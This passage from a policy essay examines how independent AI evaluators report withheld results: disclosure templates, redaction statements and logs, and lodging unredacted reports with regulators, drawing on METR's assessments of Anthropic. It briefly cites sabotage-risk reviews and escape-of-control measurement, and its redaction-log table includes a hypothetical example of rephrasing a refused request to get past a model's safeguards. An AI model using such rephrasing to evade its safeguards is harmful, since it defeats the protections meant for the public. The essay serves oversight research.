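Dye's model also assumes that developers hide results only to look better. In AI evaluation, some results are too dangerous to publish, so a developer can have a good reason to report "tested and withheld", and developers with embarrassing results can claim the same reason. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing its conclusion even when it must withhold the evidence. The closest real example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about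 risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it, although they can't check the reasoning.

A template may also discourage testing. A developer that expects a bad result would rather the report say "not tested" than "tested and withheld", and could steer the evaluator towards other domains. A fixed list of domains shows which ones were not tested, so governments or customers can ask about them. Still, an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may not request access that it expects the developer to refuse.

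### Whether people are sceptical enough

The unravelling argument also requires readers to assume the worst about anything left out, and people may not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with volunteers who played for money. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it truthfully or withhold it. Another, the receiver, then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

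Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. An earlier version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts, and attributes the lack of voluntary disclosure in real markets to consumers not being sceptical enough about withheld information.

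These results show a limit to what a template can achieve. The receivers knew that the sender had information, as readers of a "tested and withheld" entry would, and many of them still interpreted silence too favourably. Readers of safety reports are also unlikely to get the feedback that helped the receivers, because they seldom find out what a report left out. However, the volunteers were not specialists. Regulators, journalists and rival evaluators read many reports and have more reason to be suspicious, and a template would show them what to ask about. To leave other readers less to infer, the evaluator could state in each "withheld" entry whether the missing results are more worrying than the published ones.

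### Existing standards for reports

The most detailed template so far covers chemical and biological tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests and provide a three-page form. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the test was built and scored, how the model was prompted, the scores, comparisons with humans, and how the results are interpreted. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

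Several of these criteria make selective reporting harder. A report must give the number of questions the model answered. If the testers used only part of a longer test, the report must also explain how they chose the questions to get full credit. It must state what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the testers set that score before or after running the test. It should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, which could expose some softening of the findings.

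STREAM also has a version of "tested and withheld". A developer can omit sensitive details without losing points if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. This is stronger than a table entry alone because someone outside the company has seen the missing material.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which they had helped to write. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two people scored the report separately and settled their differences with a third. Reed and colleagues also sent the scores to the companies for comment.

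At least one of the three reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria counted, and at least one partly or fully met 16. None met the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of how the testers had prompted the model, and none specified what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Individual tests scored lower than these totals. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure the standard's effect.

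One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, but a reader who didn't know that a harder one existed could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

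STREAM's criteria apply only to the tests that a report presents, and none of them requires a full list of the tests that were run. If a developer runs five tests and presents four, the report could score perfectly even if the omitted test was the most alarming. A table giving the number of tests in each domain would complement STREAM because it can show that something is missing, though it provides little detail.

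The EU Code of Practice comes closer to forbidding blanks. Each developer that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which the Code doesn't require it to publish in full. The report must describe the model, explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and document how it identified, analysed and reduced them. It must also include available reports from independent evaluators or, if none took part, justify their absence. This last rule forces a statement either way, but it applies to the evaluation as a whole, so a developer could satisfy it with an outside report on cyberattack alone.

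Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it tells readers which versions of a model it could test and states publicly if its access was too limited to assess something relevant. It also says that developers can't redact results to hide unfavourable findings, and that it discloses whether any redactions affect its conclusions. These promises cover much of what "access refused" and "tested and withheld" would disclose, but SecureBio decides for itself what is relevant enough to mention.

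The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. It would allow only temporary redactions, for a short list of reasons that excludes embarrassment.

### Boilerplate and box-ticking

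Medicine has used reporting checklists for much longer. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and hundreds of journals endorse it. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues pooled 50 studies of its effect, covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Better journals may also be more likely to endorse a checklist, which may explain part of the difference. Reporting remained incomplete even in the journals that endorsed CONSORT.

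Journals can also endorse a checklist without enforcing it. Goldacre and colleagues applied the CONSORT standard in COMPare. All five journals in that project endorsed it, yet most of the trials they published broke its rule on declaring changes. Somebody therefore has to refuse incomplete AI evaluation reports. A journal can refuse a paper, but an evaluator usually publishes on its own website. A government that used these reports, or a buyer that relied on them, could instead reject any report with an empty row.

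An evaluator could also fill in a row without saying anything useful, for example by pasting "withheld for security reasons" into every report. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected comments on holding AI companies to account, some respondents warned that audits can lead to "rote checklist compliance". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether it describes how people developed the test. Requiring numbers and dates in a table of domains would make its entries similarly concrete, because a statement like "ran 12 tests" is either true or false.

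Precise questions have the opposite weakness, since a truthful answer can mislead. AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR answered "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct, because talks aren't employment, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed a conflict of interest that journals' rules are written to catch. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own free-text disclosures in the same report. This is a good reason for a template to require an explanation next to every entry.

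Governments that run evaluations have not settled how strict a template should be. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) proposes minimum contents for every report, including the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The department expects templates to spread but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. This concern applies more to long forms like STREAM than to a table with five possible entries. Evaluators can describe unusual tests however they like and still state whether they tested a domain.

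### When "withheld" gives away the answer

A more serious objection is that "tested and withheld" can itself reveal a dangerous ability. If evaluators publish reassuring biological results and withhold alarming ones, anyone who sees "withheld" in the biology row can infer that the model is dangerous and know which model to try, even though the entry doesn't show them how to use the ability.

How much this helps an attacker depends on what is already public. Developers often announce the conclusion themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. After an announcement like that, a "withheld" entry gives an attacker almost no new information. The entry is riskier for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't add safeguards to copies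 people already have.

An evaluator can make a "withheld" entry less revealing by withholding some harmless results too. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous biological ability. If evaluators withhold results only for dangerous models, "withheld" always means danger. If they also withhold results for a random half of the harmless models, an average of 5.5 models in ten are marked "withheld" and one of those is dangerous, so the probability of danger is about 18%. If they withhold every result, the probability is 10%, the same as before reading the report. But hiding the one dangerous result this way also means hiding nine reassuring ones.

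American intelligence agencies use a more extreme form of this approach. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. American lawyers still call this a Glomar response. It protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there are no records, since otherwise the response would reveal that records exist.

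For an AI evaluator, the equivalent would be refusing to say whether it had tested a domain. This would hide more than "tested and withheld" does, but it would bring back the uncertainty in Dye's model, where readers can't tell whether a result is hidden or doesn't exist, and the worst results stay hidden. It would also protect a developer from embarrassment as well as it protects the public. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court limited this uncertainty for government records by requiring the agency to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible, and by allowing a judge to examine secret explanations in private. An AI evaluator would similarly need someone outside to check its reasons for refusing.

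The refusal also fails once the information is public. In 2013 the same appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the subject publicly. Similarly, a developer that advertises its biological testing at a product launch would have little basis for asking its evaluator to neither confirm nor deny that the tests took place.

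For most domains, an evaluator could withhold dangerous details and still always state whether it tested. It would withhold the same kinds of detail whether the results were good or bad. It would need to announce this policy before testing, for instance in its register entry, because readers would rightly be suspicious if it adopted the policy only after seeing the results.

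## Redaction statements and redaction logs

Readers learn from a "tested and withheld" entry in a template that results in a risk domain are missing, but not whether the evaluator cut one table or most of its evidence. An evaluator can fill this gap with a redaction statement, a short public declaration of whether it made redactions and whether they matter to its conclusions. It can go further with a redaction log, a public list that describes each missing passage without revealing its content and gives the reason for withholding it. METR has moved from loose notes about developers' review rights to regular redaction statements, and in one case to something close to a log.

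### From a forum comment to a standing policy

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this in a note on independence, but the report did not list what was removed as a result. The only list was in a reply that Lucas Sato, a METR employee, wrote to another user on LessWrong, an online forum. METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

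His three lines amount to a small redaction log and would have fitted easily into the report. They contain nothing dangerous, and a careful reader can use them to decide what to ask about. For example, the checklist was a set of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, so a reader may well want to know what OpenAI confirmed and in what words. But most people who read the evaluation will never see the comment. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, as they did the later post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

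Anthropic tried something different in October 2025. It had written a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work, and it gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish. It then asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions on four criteria:

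- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic redacted, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gives readers some assurance that the unmarked text is complete. METR also agreed that everything redacted could help someone misuse a model or help a competitor.

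METR asked for more disclosure in one place, recommending that Anthropic at least summarise its redacted grounds for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an older model. The published version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms. Readers still don't have the estimate, but they know that METR has seen it and considered its redaction one of the few that were material to METR's assessment.

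In March 2026 METR again read an unredacted Anthropic report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed its redactions. A review of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, showed a limit of this approach. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. But it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how staff used the models. The report only summarised the results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A company can therefore avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document from the start, and a log of redacted passages would not record the omission.

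By May 2026, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which opens with a redaction statement. The statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no participating company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR calls a statement "qualified" when it discloses an important redaction. Financial auditors use the word similarly. A qualified opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture except for a problem the auditor names, and an unqualified opinion has no such exception. An evaluator's unqualified statement might be "We redacted nothing important to our conclusions", and a qualified one might add "except the figures behind our estimate in chapter 3".

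The pilot's terms weakened this statement by leaving METR to decide which redactions were relevant enough to mention. METR also acknowledged setting "a relatively high bar" for pushing back on redactions, because it needed good relations with the companies. The terms also let companies leave silently. If a fifth company had done so, the report would have omitted everything about it, and the redaction statement would still have been true because it covers only the companies that took part.

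Redaction statements also don't cover rewriting. For its September 2026 summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to "review and edit the text", and METR approved the result. If Anthropic had softened a blunt sentence, METR could still have truthfully declared that there were no redactions.

METR set out firmer terms in its approach to transparency, published on October 14, 2026. In its later work with Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. Such a right matters because a developer that can veto a whole report can also veto its redaction statement. If an evaluator has this right and always makes a statement, readers can treat a report without one as a warning.

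### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR used this right three weeks later, in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on August 12, and together worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

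The data even included forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). But Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

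Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence readers can see is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

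A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, and 2.9 would mean that it had almost tripled in speed. The public data can't settle the matter, so the rest of the evidence is important, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the material was confidential and might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for similar reasons. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

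METR's table of important evidence lists several items that METR couldn't describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power through better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Still, METR stated that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

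The table describes the missing evidence, such as Anthropic's forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress, specifically enough that a legislator could request the documents by name. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Readers still can't repeat METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might be less certain than METR.

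In October, Anthropic had explained that it was having evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" because it couldn't publish everything itself. On the most important points in this assessment, the public got the conclusions but not the evidence. One defence of the redactions is that the evaluators wouldn't have had access without them. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. That seems reasonable for a first attempt, since the public learned much more than it would have from no assessment. The defence is weaker as a permanent rule, because a developer that can redact anything non-public has no reason to separate details that would really help a rival from those that are merely awkward.

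One gap in the assessment involved no redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about it because METR chose to tell them. A log limited to redacted passages would have had no entry for it, because there was no finding to redact.

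### Duties to justify a redaction

Anthropic gave one general reason for the redactions in the November assessment. Some laws ask for more.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause covers developers' own documents, not evaluators' reports, though an evaluator could copy it into a contract. Its main weakness is that no official routinely compares the published and unredacted versions, although the five-year rule preserves the original for an investigator who later has grounds to ask for it.

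Since 1973, American courts have required the government to give item-by-item reasons for withholding requested documents. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for government reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused, offering a general sworn statement that the documents were exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a federal appeals court found that this left the requester arguing about documents he had never read and the judge searching a large pile of paper without help from an opposing side. The court required the government to divide the documents into parts and give a specific exemption and an explanation for each withheld part. Lawyers now call the resulting list a Vaughn index.

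A typical row gives a document's date, author and general subject, the exemption claimed, and the harm that release would cause. The requester can challenge a row that looks weak, and the judge can read the original in private. Agencies take the task seriously because they carry the burden of proof and can lose the case if their explanation is poor. But they usually have to produce an index only after somebody sues, which can be years after the request, and by then an AI model may be obsolete.

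Agencies also filled in the rows with stock phrases. In *King v. Department of Justice* (1987), the FBI had marked its deletions with codes, each standing for a standard reason. The same appeals court ruled that general descriptions of the material, paired with general descriptions of the harm, were not enough. An evaluator could apply a similar test to its log and reject any reason that would fit any other entry equally well. This test rules out "Commercially sensitive" but allows "Gives the ratio of two kinds of training compute, which a rival could copy within weeks", although a cautious developer might think that the second reason already reveals too much.

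The European Medicines Agency checks companies' reasons for redactions before publishing their reports. Under Policy 0070, it publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company that wants to hide commercial information marks the passages and explains in a justification table how disclosing each one would harm its interests. Agency staff, who have the full text, accept or reject each proposed redaction. They reject it if, for example, the information is already public or the explanation is too vague. In the first year of publication, they rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed.

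Those early refusals suggest that companies claim much more commercial secrecy than they can defend to someone who has read the passage. They don't prove bad faith, since a company risks little by asking and both sides were still learning what the agency would accept. AI developers' claims might also hold up better under the same scrutiny, because a training method that a rival can copy next month is more sensitive than the results of a finished drug trial. The agency's advantage over METR is that it can refuse a redaction. Both read the full text and can judge each reason. Under its newer terms with Anthropic, METR may say publicly that it finds a redaction unjustified, but it can't restore the passage.

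### One entry at three levels of detail

Every log has to describe what is missing without giving it away. Suppose again that an evaluator runs 12 tests on growing a virus, and that it published a numbered outline of them beforehand. It withholds the result of test 7, and could record this in a sparse, moderate or detailed way:

| Level | Log entry | What a reader can check | What an attacker can infer |
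|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | "Redaction 4. One passage. Reason: public safety." | Whether the report has as many marked gaps as the log has entries | Almost nothing |
| Moderate | "Redaction 4. Result of test 7 of 12 on growing a virus, about 200 words. The developer asked for this redaction. Reason: the passage includes working instructions. Important to our conclusion: yes." | Also whether the missing result belongs to a registered test, who wanted it out, and whether the conclusion rests on hidden evidence | That the model produced working instructions for some part of the process |
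| Detailed | "Redaction 4. Result of test 7 of 12, in which the model worked out why a virus culture had failed. It scored above the level we had registered as worrying, once we rephrased a request that it had refused." | Also whether the published conclusion is too mild for this result | Which problem to bring to the model, and that rephrasing gets past its safeguards |

The sparse entry lets a reader count redactions but not question any of them. The moderate entry is enough to catch a missing result, and it gives a regulator or journalist something specific to ask about. Only the detailed entry helps against softening. If the report concluded that there was "no significant evidence of meaningful help", a reader who knew that one test had exceeded the worrying level would see the problem, but that test result is also the part of the entry most useful to an attacker.

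The evaluator would therefore do best to publish the moderate entry for a dangerous passage and give the detailed one to a government body. If the passage is only commercially sensitive, the main concern is rival companies, and the secret becomes less valuable to them over time. An evaluator could then publish a moderate entry at first and replace it with a detailed one after a year or two.

The layout of a report can also reveal redacted text. In a 2022 paper, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko showed that the exact spacing of the letters around a blacked-out name in a PDF can be enough to identify the name. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing every redacted passage with the same fixed-size marker and rounding the passage lengths given in the log.

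### Harmless entries that add up

An evaluator may check every log entry for dangerous information and still reveal a secret, because readers can combine entries with each other and with the rest of the report. Suppose the report states that the model passed 7 of the 12 virus tests. It publishes 10 results, including 5 passes, and the log lists tests 4 and 9 as withheld. No one fact reveals a withheld result, but readers can subtract the 5 published passes from the total of 7 and learn that the model passed both withheld tests.

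The evaluator could prevent this by giving a total only for the ten published tests. Alternatively, it could keep the full total and also withhold one of the failed tests. The hidden group would then contain three tests and two passes, so a reader could infer only a two-in-three chance that each test was passed. This would keep a harmless result from readers, so changing the total is better when the full total isn't needed.

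Readers can use similar reasoning to infer commercial secrets. METR disclosed that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and that Anthropic had redacted estimates of algorithmic progress. From these two disclosures, a rival could reasonably guess that better methods were an important part of the explanation, and shift some of its researchers accordingly. The guess is vague, and the rival may well have made it already. But if METR publishes a similar table every few months, changes between tables could reveal more than any single table.

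American intelligence agencies call this the mosaic problem, and courts have accepted it as a reason for secrecy. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), Morton Halperin, a former official, had asked what the agency paid its outside lawyers. The appeals court let the CIA withhold the fees, partly because a skilled analyst might work out the size of a covert operation from its legal bill.

Anything might be a piece of some mosaic, so a developer could use the argument to withhold whatever it liked. An evaluator can ask the developer which published facts, combined with this entry, would reveal what secret. In the virus example, the developer could answer in one sentence. If it can't answer even in private, the argument deserves little weight. Somebody also needs to read the whole log alongside the report and earlier logs before publication, because a person who checks one entry at a time will miss such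 combinations.

### Deciding which redactions matter

METR's redaction statements cover information that was important to its own conclusions, but readers may have other questions. According to Sato, redacting the details of the GPT-5 assurance checklist had no effect on METR's conclusions, but someone studying how far evaluators rely on developers' promises would consider it the most interesting of the three redactions. In the May 2026 pilot, METR left out some details that had supported its key claims. Omitting them didn't change what METR believed, but it may have made the claims less convincing to others.

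Small redactions can also matter together when none of them matters alone. If a company redacts ten minor examples of a model misbehaving, an evaluator could truthfully call each one unimportant, but readers would no longer get the impression that misbehaviour was common. Financial auditors face the same problem with small errors in a company's accounts. Their standards require them to list every error that isn't clearly trivial and judge the combined effect. An evaluator could do the same with redactions.

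The judgment is harder in AI than in accounting because the field has few agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". She points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Her argument applies to redaction statements too. Where experts disagree about what the evidence means, they will also disagree about which pieces are important, and a reader told only that the redactions contain "nothing important to our conclusions" can't tell whether another expert would agree.

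Evaluators also have a reason to be lenient. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This could lead even an honest evaluator to give the developer the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and readers won't learn which cases were close.

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to list every redaction and say which ones it considers important, so that readers can disagree. Putting the important entries first would largely prevent a long list from hiding them among trivial ones. Software could also generate the list, so that the evaluator doesn't choose what to include. If the evaluator has committed to its draft before the developer's review, a program can later compare that draft with the published report and number every difference, including both deletions and rewritten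 sentences. The evaluator would then only have to describe each difference. Anyone who holds the unredacted draft could rerun the comparison to confirm that the log is complete.

Even a full redaction log would not show anything the evaluator never put in the draft. An evaluator that has worked with a developer before knows roughly what the developer will strike out, and may leave it out of the draft to save both of them time.

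## Lodging the unredacted report with a regulator

An evaluator that can't publish a passage could still lodge the unredacted report with a public authority that has to keep it confidential. Officials could then read the omitted passage and compare the full report with the published version. No government has made this a routine part of AI evaluation, as a British parliamentary committee found when it asked for one of these reports.

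On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked for the unredacted report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) repeated the company's earlier explanation that the missing information could help rival developers, and applied it to all the redactions together. White also wrote: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work."

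Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. White's letter doesn't address this point. Anthropic's reason applies to someone reading in confidence only if they might pass the material on.

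Anthropic would have some grounds for that worry. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. A committee of politicians can promise confidentiality, but it can also decide that the public interest requires publication. A regulator can give a firmer promise if its staff would commit a crime by disclosing a company's secrets. Whether lodging works therefore depends heavily on which authority receives the report and what law binds it.

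### How a deposit would work

According to Faisal, Anthropic received the unredacted report on October 22, two weeks before METR published its redacted version. If METR had been under a duty to lodge, the process could have started that day:

1. The evaluator sends the authority the same draft that it sends the developer, with a list of every test it ran and the results.
2. The authority records the date and a hash of the file, and issues a receipt number, which the evaluator prints in its public report.
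3. During the developer's review, the evaluator lodges each new version and the developer's requests for changes.
4. When the report comes out, an official compares it with the first draft.
5. Within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, the official publishes a short finding, such as "The public version leaves out three results. One of them would have supported a more worrying conclusion."

A passive archive would stop after step 3. It would cost little to run and would preserve evidence for an investigator who later has a reason to look. It may also discourage a developer from demanding a cut it couldn't defend, since somebody could read the demand after an accident. But the archive gives readers of a new report no information about the model it covers. If an authority has to carry out steps 4 and 5, readers get an answer while it is still useful, though they have to trust the official's judgment.

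Like a redaction log, this comparison can't reveal a result that the evaluator left out of its draft, so the official also needs the list of tests and results from step 1, preferably generated by the testing software.

A law could require either the developer or the evaluator to lodge the report. Developers are easier to regulate, because the new AI laws already apply to them and they can pay fines. But the report might embarrass the developer, and an official with only the developer's copy couldn't tell whether it was the original. An evaluator can vouch for its own draft. However, evaluators depend on developers for access, and their contracts usually forbid them to pass on confidential information, so the law would have to override those contracts. British law already does something similar for bank auditors. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an auditor who in good faith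 gives a regulator relevant information about a client breaches no duty to that client, and in some circumstances the auditor must report.

Requiring both sides to lodge a copy would be safer still, because the authority could compare the hashes and ask about any mismatch. Evidence from tax collection suggests that such matching works. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that for 2014 to 2016 taxpayers misreported about 6% of the income that banks and other third parties reported to it in detail but did not withhold tax from. Where third parties reported little or nothing, the figure was about 55%. These kinds of income also differ in other ways, but the gap is large, and taxpayers know that a computer will compare their returns with the third parties' reports.

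### What authorities can obtain today

The European Union comes closest to requiring a deposit. A developer that signs the Code of Practice has to give the EU's AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, with no redactions except where national security law requires them. The developer can take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in what they receive.

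The Code requires the Model Report to include available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and it accepts web links to them. A developer could therefore comply by linking to the evaluator's redacted public report. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand further information from developers to check their compliance, so it could ask for an evaluator's original draft.

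California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. "Any assessment" might include one by an outside evaluator, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concerned internal use. But the state would still receive the developer's summary rather than the original, so officials couldn't check whether it had softened the evaluator's conclusion.

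Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see a developer's safety protocol, with no redactions except those that federal law requires. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to SB 53 and gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The right to see an unredacted protocol covers the developer's plan for managing risk, but not what an evaluator found when it tested the model.

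The US federal government tests models itself under a voluntary framework. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The administration has declined to publish the framework, and prominent organisations from the left and the right have asked for it in a joint letter, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers also have to hand over reports by other evaluators. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board rather than to a regulator.

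Britain has expert officials but few powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, described the AI Security Institute as internationally recognised but "not a regulator". It listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and of independent verification of safety claims. The institute relies on companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and that goodwill can vary from one model to the next. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, Semafor reported. In December White refused the committee's request in a letter that also praised the company's work with the institute.

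None of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to lodge an outside evaluator's unredacted report. The laws and codes cover documents that developers write, and the testing programmes cover models. An evaluator could volunteer a copy if its contract with the developer allowed it, but a developer that has asked for a redaction for secrecy has little reason to agree to that.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

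The best evidence for lodging comes from medicine, where companies have sent full results to regulators for decades. A company that intends to use a trial to get a drug approved in the United States has to register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state in advance how it will measure success. Afterwards it submits the results, good or bad, and FDA staff analyse the data themselves. The company chooses whether to also publish the trial in a medical journal.

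The psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the two records in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They took 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004 and collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and compared its main conclusion with the FDA's:

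| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same as agreement) | 1 |
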